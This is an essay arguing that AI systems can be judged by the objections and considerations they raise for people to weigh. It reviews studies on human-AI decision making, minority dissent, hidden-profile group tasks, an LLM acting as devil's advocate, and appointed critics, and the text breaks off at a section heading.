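# Evaluating AI as a generator of considerations rather than a source of answers

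## What does it mean to judge an AI by the considerations it raises?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and responds to prompts with text. People mostly use LLMs to get answers, such as a diagnosis or a piece of working code, and researchers mostly evaluate LLMs by counting correct answers. People can also use an LLM to find considerations they have overlooked, and then make up their own minds. That use needs a different test, one that measures whether the person reasons better as a result.

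Suppose a manager at a small company is hiring someone to run customer support and leans towards the most experienced of three candidates. The manager could give an LLM the three CVs, ask "whom should I hire?", and get a name with some reasons. Or the manager could describe the plan and ask "what am I missing?". The LLM might point out that the favourite has only led large teams, whereas this post means working alone for the first year, or that both of the favourite's referees come from the same employer. It might also suggest that most customer complaints concern one fault in the billing software, so the company may need an engineer more than a head of support.

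All of these are considerations, meaning points that a human or machine adviser raises for a person to weigh before judging. The point about large teams is an objection, a consideration offered as counting against a view the person holds or is examining. The point about billing is an alternative framing, a different way of stating the problem, its options or its aims. An objection is sound if its claims are true and it does count against the view, and unsound otherwise.

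The share of correct outputs is a sensible score for questions with one right answer, but a poor one for a list of objections. Suppose one LLM gives the manager ten objections, nine of them sound, but the manager had already thought of all nine. Another gives ten, of which only two are sound, but one of those exposes a mistake that would have cost a year's salary. The first model scores 90% and the second 20%, even though only the second prevented a mistake. (If the eight unsound objections took a week to check, the manager might still prefer the first.) The score also doesn't account for what a list leaves out, so a model could score well with only safe remarks, such as a reminder to call the referees.

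### Four ways an objection can turn out

Whether an objection is sound and whether it helps are separate questions, which leaves four cases.

A sound objection can help. The manager reads the point about large teams, phones a referee and learns that the favourite candidate has not dealt with a customer directly in six years. The manager may then pick somebody else, or hire the favourite anyway and budget for an assistant. Either way, the manager now takes into account a fact they had missed.

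A sound objection can also have no effect, or do harm. If it is eleventh in a list of fifteen, the manager may skim past it. The manager may also give it too much weight and reject the favourite at once, without noticing that the other two candidates have never worked alone either.

An unsound objection can prompt a useful check. Suppose an LLM's objection to a hiring manager's preferred candidate is that the candidate left their last job after eight months. This is false, because the eight months on the CV were a secondment. But when the manager rereads the CV to check, they notice that the candidate's work permit expires in March. Psychologists who study dissent have long argued that, similarly, even a mistaken minority in a group can improve the majority's thinking.

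The same false statement can mislead a hiring manager into rejecting the best candidate, or the manager can spend an afternoon disproving it and learn nothing else. A spurious concern is an unsound or trivial objection that takes time to check and dismiss. A trivial objection may be true, as when the favourite candidate's covering letter contains a typing error.

The LLM's statement about the eight months is identical in the good outcome and the bad one, so nobody could tell them apart from its output alone. A test has to compare what the manager did next with what the manager would have done without the objection. It also has to cover many decisions, because one lucky discovery made while refuting a false claim is no reason to want more false claims.

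Even on questions with an answer key, a model's own accuracy is a weak guide to what people get from it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark to measure the accuracy of two models alone, of people alone, and of people who could chat with one of the models. Question by question, the correlation between the model's accuracy and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Measurement noise does not explain why the correlation was this low, since the paper calculates that noise alone would have left it at 0.88 or higher. The correlation between the model's accuracy and people's improvement over working alone was lower still, at 0.26 to 0.27. One model beat the other by 25 percentage points when tested alone, but by less than 10 when people used them.

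In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Working alone, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, but many users then left it out of their final answer, which explains some of the gap. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions users finally listed were correct. So the models were in effect supplying possibilities for people to weigh, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate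 than the models' suggestions.

Both studies used models from 2024, which are much weaker than current ones. Better models may well ask better questions and reduce the losses seen in the medical study. But those losses arose in the exchange between model and person, so a test of the model alone would have missed them.

### Proposals for building AI this way

The most direct case for an AI that raises considerations is *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), an opinion article by Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar in *Communications of the ACM*. It starts with a history professor who asks the Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot replies that there is a "general consensus" that Jefferson was a complex figure who championed democracy and owned slaves. Sarkar argues that nobody can simply mark such a reply correct or incorrect. A historian would ask who constructed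 this account, from what sources, and what other accounts exist, but most users aren't trained to ask these questions.

Sarkar's remedy is AI as a "provocateur" that criticises the user's writing instead of producing it. It looks for weak arguments and unstated assumptions, offers other perspectives, and asks whether the task is worth doing at all. Sarkar expects constant criticism to frustrate people, and so considers tools other than chat, such as word processors that map a document's arguments or spreadsheets that get users to spell out the assumptions behind a projection. Even a system's errors might be useful if the software displayed them in a way that prompted reflection, just as an unsound objection can lead to a useful check.

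Much of Sarkar's evidence comes from education, where argument-mapping software has helped learners, and Sarkar grants that this may not carry over to office work. The article also lists what was missing in 2024, including benchmark tasks for provocateurs and agreement on what kind of provocations to show, how many and how often. Researchers have since begun to fill these gaps. *It makes you think* (2025) describes a small trial on a shortlisting task, and *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) covers provocations fitted to a particular field.

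*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar position from argumentation theory, the study of how people argue and how they should. Musi and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the same issue in two ways. When a child asked how to convince their parents that they needed a new smartphone, ChatGPT gave a plan of persuasion. When the question was whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it listed things to think about, such as the child's age and the family's finances. It raised considerations only when the wording invited them. Musi and colleagues would rather have the LLM play four "parrots", which question the user's starting point, rebut the user's arguments, offer alternatives and point out fallacies. The parrots are supposed to improve the user's reasoning "regardless of their performance". That seems too strong. A parrot that is sometimes wrong can still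 be useful, but one that produced mostly spurious concerns would fail to improve the user's reasoning, which is the standard Musi and colleagues set.

Decision-support tools typically recommend an option and explain why. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews evidence that people often accept such recommendations when they are wrong or reject them when they are right, and that explanations do little to help because many people do not engage with them. Miller compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to decide and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you propose, gives you evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you mention, and never gives an answer. At a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence of what people would use, and Miller expects many to choose less work when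 they can.

Miller calls tools that behave like Prudence "evaluative AI". Such a tool may narrow the options, but it does not necessarily recommend one. The person picks a hypothesis to examine, the tool shows the evidence for and against it, and the person can compare any two options before deciding. Miller sketches a prototype for skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen shows that the lesion's location on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

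The argument for this design is that it follows how good decision makers already think. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds more widely, a tool that supplies contrary evidence would help with the most important step.

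Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. By Miller's own checklist, evaluative AI does not help users work out what matters to the people affected by a decision. It compares options within a decision, so it would be unlikely to suggest to the manager that the company needs an engineer instead, whereas a provocateur of Sarkar's kind might. Narrowing seven diagnoses to three is also a judgement, and if the tool wrongly drops one, the user may never think to ask about it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports more accurate decisions with evaluative AI than with recommendations, while *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports similar accuracy.

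Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, try to make the idea precise enough to compute. Their formal problem has these parts:

- a set of hypotheses H and a set of pieces of evidence E;
- an initial weight τ(x) between 0 and 1 for each hypothesis or piece of evidence x, for how plausible it is before anything else counts;
- "pro" and "con" links, which can run from evidence to a hypothesis, from one piece of evidence to another, or from one hypothesis to another;
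- a weight w(r) between 0 and 1 for each link r, for how strong its influence is.

The task is to rank the hypotheses by plausibility, with ties allowed. Yin and colleagues treat the problem as a graph of arguments in which pro links are support and con links are attack. An algorithm computes a final strength for each argument from its initial weight and the strengths of its supporters and attackers. In their example, symptoms count for or against diagnoses, and diagnoses count for or against treatments. With every initial weight at 0.5 and every link at 1, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. A doctor who thinks the graph gives too much weight to the cough can lower that weight, or add missing evidence, and see whether the ranking changes.

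They also propose principles that a ranking should satisfy. For instance, new evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and small changes in the evidence should not cause large reversals. Several existing methods satisfy the first principle, but it is unclear whether any satisfies the second.

This makes the system's reasoning much easier to inspect and dispute. It is less clear that the system still works like Prudence. A ranking puts one option first, and Miller warned in 2023 that showing a probability for each option might fix people's attention on the most likely one, much as a recommendation does. Yin and colleagues reply that the ranking expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision, but they report no experiment on whether users take it that way. They also suggest scoring rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree.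 This requires a correct ranking to compare with, so the evaluation again depends on an answer key. The method also assumes that somebody has already built the graph correctly, but the soundness of an objection depends largely on whether its claim is true and its link to the hypothesis is real.

### Why not just take the answer?

Models now often answer better than the people who consult them. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard published cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. Park Jeong-min of the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) relays the criticism that in a real hospital, specialists or whole teams would handle the hard cases. That is fair, but the gap is wide. Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies in which doctors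 with AI help did worse than the AI alone. When a question has a checkable answer and the model is reliably better at finding it, asking a person to weigh considerations may make the result worse. Miller partly agrees, allowing that recommendations may be the better choice when stakes are low, time is short or there are very many decisions to make.

Many questions have no answer that anyone can check, or none that can be checked before it is too late to matter. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A good record on checkable questions is therefore limited evidence of how well an AI handles other questions, where a user has little to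 go on except the reasons it gives.

Other questions depend on what the user wants. The manager may care more about keeping the current team together than about response times, and may not have noticed that the two conflict. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) calls for "pre-conclusive" tools, which contribute to a person's reasoning but leave the conclusion to them, partly because so many decisions involve values. Koon also describes how reliance on answers could reinforce itself. A system outperforms people on some narrow criterion, people take that success as a reason to hand over more decisions, and they gradually lose sight of whatever the criterion left out, along with the means of noticing that it is missing.

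Some questions also depend on facts that only the user has. In 16 of the 30 medical conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. Models will get more of this information as people connect them to their files and email, and a good model can ask for what is missing. But people often leave out a fact because they do not see that it matters. The manager may know that the only colleague who could train a new head of support is about to resign, but may not connect this with the hiring plan until reading the objection about working alone.

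## Can an objection help when it is wrong?

A wrong objection can still help if checking it leads someone to notice a real problem. For example, a manager might reread a CV to check an objection that turns out to be false, and notice that the candidate's work permit is about to expire. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether wrong objections reliably help, mostly by exposing people to a dissenter and observing how their thinking changes.

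### Nemeth's thesis

Early research on minorities examined how a few people can win over the many. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth was more interested in how dissent affects people who keep their own view. Nemeth claims that hearing a dissenter makes them think more widely, and wrote in *Minority Influence Theory* (2010) that dissenters stimulate original thinking "even when they are wrong".

*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) sets out the explanation, which starts from stress. Someone who disagrees with most of the room assumes that the majority is probably right, and fears its disapproval. Stress narrows attention, so this person thinks mainly about the majority's answer and tends to adopt it. Nemeth calls this convergent thinking. Someone who faces only one or two dissenters assumes that they are wrong and has little to fear from them, so this person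 is relaxed enough to look at the whole problem again and may notice an answer that nobody has proposed. Nemeth calls this divergent thinking.

Nemeth and Wachtler (1983), in *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*, tested the idea with a visual puzzle. Groups of six people saw slides showing a standard figure and six comparison figures, and had to pick out every comparison figure that contained the standard. Three of the six did. One figure was easy to judge and the rest were hard. Each group included either two or four actors, who all gave the same two answers, the easy figure and one of the hard ones. The experimenters also varied whether the actors were right or wrong about the hard figure.

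People copied the actors' answers more when the actors were in the majority, whether or not those answers were correct. When the actors were in the minority, people more often named figures that the actors had not mentioned. Correct new answers became more common but wrong ones did not, which suggests that these people were looking harder and not just trying to be different.

In another experiment, the dissenters were more obviously wrong. Nemeth had people hear either a majority or a minority call blue stimuli green, then asked them for word associations to "blue" and "green". People who had heard the minority gave more associations, and less common ones, than people who had heard the majority or no such judgement. The false claim contained no useful information, so any benefit must have come from its effect on how people thought.

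Unusual associations are not better judgements, though. De Dreu and Beersma (2001), in *Minority influence in organizations*, point out that a team must also drop the useless ideas and develop the promising ones. They describe two studies in which working teams with more dissent were more innovative, especially where members had a real part in decisions. Both studies were surveys, so the innovative teams may have tolerated dissent for other reasons.

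An independent test came closer to measuring good judgement. In *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, Martin and Hewstone (1999) gave people a problem and one of three solutions, attributed to either a majority or a minority. Only one of the three solutions was the best. People then tackled a second problem with a similar structure. Those who had read a minority's solution were more likely to find the best answer to the second problem, and an inferior solution helped as much as the best one. The other half of Nemeth's theory predicts that people will carry a majority's solution over to the new problem, but they did not.

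Being outnumbered may also matter less than Nemeth supposed. Butera and colleagues review a long dispute about experiments in which people heard someone call a blue slide green and then reported the colour of the afterimage. In the original study, only a dissenter in the minority changed what people saw. Later researchers found the same change with both majorities and minorities, and concluded that any surprising answer makes people look more closely at the slide. If that holds for reasoning too, an objection from an LLM could have the same effect, even though an LLM is not a minority in any group. But many users may presume that an LLM is right, just as people in these experiments presumed that a majority was right. Its objections might then draw them towards its view instead of making them think more widely. Experiments with human dissenters cannot settle which effect is stronger.

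Research on minority dissent suggests that a wrong objection has to be plausible enough to need checking. Butera and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Gabriel Mugny in which a dissenting minority changed people's judgements indirectly, without getting them to adopt its answer. The effect disappeared when the experimenter first explained that the task involved optical illusions. People could then dismiss the odd answers as errors and had no reason to look again. De Dreu and Beersma report that majorities find it easier to ignore a minority whose arguments are weak and easy to refute.

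### Hidden profiles

Participants in Nemeth's puzzle had everything they needed on the slide, but in many real decisions the missing fact is something a colleague knows. Psychologists study such decisions with a hidden profile, a group task in which members can find the best option only by pooling facts they hold privately.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, built one around an airline that is choosing a pilot. There are four candidates, each with ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or being a know-it-all. Three committee members share some of these facts, and each holds others alone. The facts fall out like this:

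| | Candidates A, B and D (each) | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Facts all three members have | 4 good, 0 bad | 1 good, 3 bad |
| Facts only one member has | 0 good, 6 bad | 6 good, 0 bad |
| What any one member sees | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| What the group knows in total | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

Candidate C is clearly the best given all the facts, but looks like the worst to each group member, who has only some of them. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 71 students all the facts, 87% chose C. Of another 83 students who were given only one member's share, 11% chose C.

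Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985. In their experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among the members as a hidden profile. Several later studies replicated the result.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues give two reasons why groups do so badly. Members often begin by saying whom they prefer and then negotiate, so they hardly discuss the facts. When they do, they spend too much time on facts everybody already has, because any of three people can mention a shared fact but only one can mention a private one. People also tend to bring up and repeat facts that support their own favourite. To solve a hidden profile, a group has to discuss private facts that count against what most members want.

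Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups find the right answer. In some of their four-person groups, they gave all members facts that favoured the same wrong option. In others, they gave two members facts that favoured one wrong option and the other two facts that favoured another. The groups set up to disagree did no better, finding the right answer 12% of the time, against 24% for the groups set up to agree.

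This seems to count against Nemeth, though the experiment may not have produced much disagreement. Stasser and Titus controlled the facts participants received and hoped these would lead them to the intended preferences. According to calculations in a later reanalysis, preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 of 57 groups. Two pairs facing each other may also behave differently from a lone dissenter facing a majority.

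### When nobody in the group is right

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore controlled the preferences directly. Students studied their own facts for 25 minutes, wrote down which pilot they preferred and then handed back the sheets. The experimenters then put them into groups of three according to those preferences. They told each group that members held different facts, that one candidate was clearly best, and that the group had to agree on a choice. After losing some recordings to technical faults, they had 135 groups to analyse. In 19 of these, every member had all the facts, and all 19 groups chose C. The other 116 groups faced the hidden profile:

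| Preferences before discussion | Chose C | Share of facts mentioned | Minutes of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree on the same wrong candidate | 7% | 54% | 15 |
| Two against one, all wrong | 28% | 69% | 24 |
| All different, all wrong | 25% | 73% | 27 |
| Two against one, and the one prefers C | 65% | 66% | 23 |
| All different, and one prefers C | 59% | 75% | 28 |

Groups that began in disagreement chose C 26% of the time when no member favoured C and 62% of the time when one did, compared with 7% for groups that began in agreement. It made little difference whether one member dissented or all three preferred different people.

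Recordings of the discussions suggest how this happened. Groups that disagreed talked for longer, mentioned more of the facts and came back to them about twice as often. They were also less biased towards facts that everyone shared or that suited the speaker. On an index where 0.5 means no bias, they scored 0.55 and the groups in agreement scored 0.63. The members of one group in agreement compared preferences, found that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts. The longer arguments over A, B and D also led groups to mention more facts about C, even when nobody was arguing for C. Groups in agreement mentioned 46% of the facts about C, groups with only wrong preferences mentioned 58%, and groups with a supporter of C mentioned 77%. Once Schulz-Hardt and colleagues controlled for how much a group had discussed C, disagreement no longer predicted success.

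Longer discussion explained more of the benefit than reduced bias did. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues still think both are necessary, because in earlier studies groups that only talked more did not decide better.

This is the best evidence that disagreement can help when everyone is wrong, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 7% is two of 28 groups, and the 26% is twelve of 46. If one more of the groups that agreed had chosen C, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Almost three quarters of the groups that disagreed with no one right still hired the wrong pilot, after talking about ten minutes longer than the groups that agreed.

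A member can reach a wrong conclusion without making a false claim. Someone who argues for B is backing the wrong candidate, but if they say that A is a know-it-all, the objection is sound because it is true and counts against A. The experiment shows that people with mistaken preferences can help a group by arguing, mostly with true facts. These people really held the views they argued for, unlike someone who has taken on the role of critic. The experiment does not show what would happen if a member invented a fault. Nemeth's experiments did include false statements, but the tasks were much simpler.

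### An LLM that does not know the answer

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested an LLM in a hidden profile task. They recruited 414 people online and put them in 138 groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes rated average, good or exceptional. The right choice was the candidate with the most exceptional ratings, who had four while the others had three each. All members saw the same four attributes, and each privately saw two more. Groups discussed the choice by text chat for at least five minutes before voting, and succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate.

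A third of the groups had no help. In another third, an LLM posted messages to the whole group, and in the rest it wrote to each member privately. The LLM, GPT-5, knew what the attributes were called but not how any candidate scored, except from what people wrote in the chat. Whenever someone posted, it rated from 0 to 100 how useful each of these would be at that moment:

- a summary of the facts mentioned so far;
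- a nudge to somebody who had contributed little;
- a devil's advocate message, which named the candidate the group was settling on and argued for a rival.

If the highest rating was above 70, the LLM wrote that message and the system posted it. The LLM was instructed not to make up ratings.

Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) succeeded. With the LLM, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did in each version. This large improvement came from a system that could not have supplied the answer at the start. Córdova and colleagues note that an earlier trial of LLM facilitation got groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. They suggest that choosing each message to suit the conversation may explain the better result.

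The trial provides much weaker evidence about objections, because it tested the devil's advocate messages together with the summaries and nudges. Nearly everyone in the LLM groups saw a summary, but only 56% of people in the private version and 76% in the shared version saw a devil's advocate message. When the task is to count exceptional ratings, a running list of who is exceptional at what may be most of the help a group needs.

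Some of the gain may also come from agreement. A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the LLM were far more likely to vote unanimously. They also wrote about 60% more messages agreeing with a choice, which one might not expect from groups with a devil's advocate.

The LLM had a modest effect on how many facts groups discussed. Of the six private facts about the right candidate, groups without help mentioned 1.7 on average, groups with the private LLM 1.9 and groups with the shared LLM 2.3. Only the difference between 1.7 and 2.3 was statistically reliable. By the end of the discussion, all three members had seen enough to identify the right candidate in 15 of the groups without help, 12 with the private LLM and 19 with the shared LLM. Groups with the private LLM still did just as well as those with the shared one, so a wider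 search for facts is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Finally, the private facts pointed each of a group's three members to a different candidate, one of whom was the right one, so the groups did not start with a shared mistake. In the pilot experiment, groups in roughly that position did well without any help. The groups that most need an objection are those that already agree on the wrong answer, and this trial was not designed to include them. Córdova and colleagues suggest a harder test in which all members get facts that favour the same wrong candidate. That would show whether an LLM can stand in for a missing dissenter.

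### A deliberately bad forecasting assistant

An older trial of people working alone with an LLM seems at first to show that even bad advice helps. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) asked people to forecast six numbers for the end of that year, such as how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide and how many roubles a dollar would buy. The analysis covered 991 people in three groups. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo prompted to reason like a "superforecaster", one of the few people who forecast exceptionally well. Another had the same model prompted to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The control group had an older, much weaker model prompted not to give forecasts.

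The biased assistant's own forecasts overestimated the number of flights by 46% and the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean by 471%. The careful assistant was closer on all six questions. Yet people who used the biased assistant made errors 28% smaller than the control group's, compared with 24% smaller for people who used the careful one, and the difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant.

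Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a capable model may have made people deliberate more, whatever the quality of its advice. That would be Nemeth's effect with a machine as the dissenter. But the control group had a weaker model, so the improvement could come from having a better conversation partner of any kind. The control model also gave no numbers, so people with the biased assistant could have improved by copying its figures. Someone who doesn't know how many planes fly each day could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and would do much better by copying a figure that is 46% too high. The results on individual questions partly fit this explanation. On a scale that makes questions comparable, the average error on the flights question was 0.39 in the control group and 0.03 with the biased assistant. On the exchange rate question, where the biased assistant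 was 70% too high, people who used it did slightly worse than the control group. A person who copies a number has received an answer, so their improvement is little evidence that objections help.

One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate, also distorted the comparison between the two assistants. The hash rate measures the computing power behind the currency and is an extremely large number. Many people entered figures that were far too small, and some may have confused it with Bitcoin's price. The biased assistant led people to much higher numbers, which in this case were closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

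With the Bitcoin question left out, the biased assistant made the typical individual more accurate but the group as a whole less accurate, probably by pushing many people in the same wrong direction. Forecasters often combine many people's guesses by taking the median, because individual errors tend to cancel out. On the remaining five questions, the error of the median forecast was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the careful assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive.

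The trial had no group working without an LLM, so it cannot show whether using the biased assistant was better than using none. Isolating the effect of the assistant's reasoning would require more control groups, such as one where the same model raises considerations without giving any numbers. Both models are also long out of date.

### What has to be within reach

In the clearest successes, a wrong answer or a mistaken preference led people to search, and they could succeed because what they needed was close by. In the visual puzzle, the overlooked figures were on the slide. In the pilot task, two people at the same table knew the missing facts, and the experimenters had told everyone that a right answer existed.

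A person working alone with an LLM may have neither advantage. The manager choosing a head of support could check the false claim about the eight months against the CV. But suppose the LLM wrongly objects that the favourite's last team was unhappy. The CV can't settle that, and referees may be too polite to say. The manager finds nothing and is left doubting a good candidate. On a hiring committee, somebody might have worked with the candidate and know the claim is false.

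Some searches also fail because people do not know what they are looking for. The students in the pilot experiment had reason to keep asking because they knew that their colleagues held different facts, but a manager who checks the eight months and finds that the LLM was wrong may reasonably stop there. Nemeth's theory predicts that people will go on to reconsider the whole problem, but participants in the experiments that support it had a small, well-defined problem.

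An LLM with access to the web and the company's files could make more facts available, but it could also check its objections before raising them, which would leave less reason to tolerate false ones. The case for tolerating a wrong objection is therefore strongest when the LLM cannot check it and the user can. For example, an LLM might wrongly guess that nobody has time to train a new head of support. The manager may then think of a colleague who does, and remember that this colleague is about to resign.

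## Does opposition work when it is only a role?

In the airline experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, the people who disagreed really preferred different pilots. An LLM instructed to find fault with a plan, however, would have found fault with the opposite plan just as readily. Organisations have long given people the same job. Researchers have compared these appointed critics both with having no critic and with people who sincerely disagree.

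### Four ways to appoint a critic

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a view, whether or not they disagree with it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began assigning an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. When a company uses a devil's advocate, the planners first write down their proposal and its assumptions. The advocate then looks for errors in the facts, reasoning and assumptions, but does not have to offer an alternative. The planners answer the criticisms or revise the proposal, and whoever is in charge decides.

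Dialectical inquiry adds a full counter-plan. One side presents its plan, data and assumptions. The other side uses the same data but opposing assumptions to build the best plan it can. The two sides debate until they agree which assumptions to keep, then build a final plan on those. Suppose a company wants an experienced head of support because it assumes that customers complain about slow replies. The other side might assume that the complaints are about faulty software and propose hiring an engineer.

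A premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, briefly makes everyone a critic. The leader explains the plan and asks the team to imagine that it has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They read these out in turn until the list is complete, and the planners then change the plan to address the most serious ones. Nobody has to oppose a colleague, because everyone starts by assuming the plan failed.

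A red team is a group that plays an opponent, such as an enemy or a competitor. Somebody first defines what the team may attack and how. The team then studies the plan or system from the opponent's side, tries to defeat it on paper or in practice, and reports the weaknesses it exploited. The defenders fix them, and the team may try again. A bank might pay a red team to break into its network, and an army might have one play the enemy in a war game.

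### Compared with having no critic

Most of the early research tested devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry against an "expert" approach, in which decision makers receive a recommendation without organised criticism. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, looked back on more than 20 years of this work and concluded that both techniques had improved group performance. Schwenk had already statistically combined the results of many experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

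How far this applies to ordinary decisions depends on what the experiments asked people to do. Schweiger and Finger (1984) point out that much of the research used multiple-cue probability learning, in which people learn to predict a number, such as a company's sales, from several clues that are each only loosely related to it. Researchers can score every prediction, but people are given the clues, whereas a good critic of a real plan often points out one that nobody had considered. Schweiger and Finger also found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results. Because earlier findings had been inconsistent too, they doubted that researchers had implemented the two techniques properly.

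Later experiments came closer to real planning. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-rising middle managers working on strategic plans. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task without a clear structure. Groups with a devil's advocate came up with better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan. The slower planning is a little surprising, since dialectical inquiry requires a second plan, and with only 25 groups the result is tentative.

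### Compared with a sincere dissenter

Nemeth had doubted for years that role-played disagreement could have the effects of real disagreement, and began to test this in 1998. Nemeth describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, four people sat at a partitioned table and thought they were discussing a personal injury case with each other by computer, but the experimenters had programmed all the messages they received. The group had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone started below $150,000. In the messages, two of the other members always agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed as well or argued for high compensation. The third member's arguments for high compensation were the same whether participants believed they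 were sincere or knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent had the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position. Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate can lead people to convince themselves they were right all along. But the difference Nemeth reports is between a devil's advocate and a sincere dissenter, so it does not show that people would have been more open-minded with no critic.

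Perhaps participants were put off because they didn't know what the advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, checked this in the second experiment. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same script in every condition. The accomplice appeared as one of these:

- a sincere dissenter;
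- a devil's advocate whose own view nobody knew;
- a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the majority;
- a devil's advocate who was known to believe the position she had to argue.

Participants then suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality. People who had faced the sincere dissenter suggested more solutions and did better on a measure that combined number and quality. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ significantly. So the benefit disappeared when the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue her position, even if everyone knew she believed it.

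In both experiments, the "sincere" dissenter was also following a script. The researchers kept the arguments the same and varied what participants believed about the speaker. This suggests that the effect of an LLM's objection may depend on how users understand its role, regardless of what, if anything, is going on inside it. Neither experiment measured whether people made better decisions. The injury case had no right answer, and a longer list of solutions does not always lead to a better choice.

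Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement with a devil's advocate. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three, whose members either all favoured the same option before the discussion or were split two against one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. A real split did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from mainly seeking information that supported their favourite option. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because a group with a real dissenter is less sure of itself and so has more reason to look at opposing evidence.

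Real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. They formed groups of three that either agreed or disagreed at the start, and gave some of the groups a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in groups that both disagreed and had an advocate. An appointed critic may therefore be better at supporting existing disagreement than at replacing it. If so, an LLM used as the critic may be of little help in a group where everybody agrees.

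These findings are consistent with Schwenk's, since a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. When a group has no sincere dissenter, or a manager is deciding alone, it matters more how a devil's advocate compares with no critic.

### Why a role might fail

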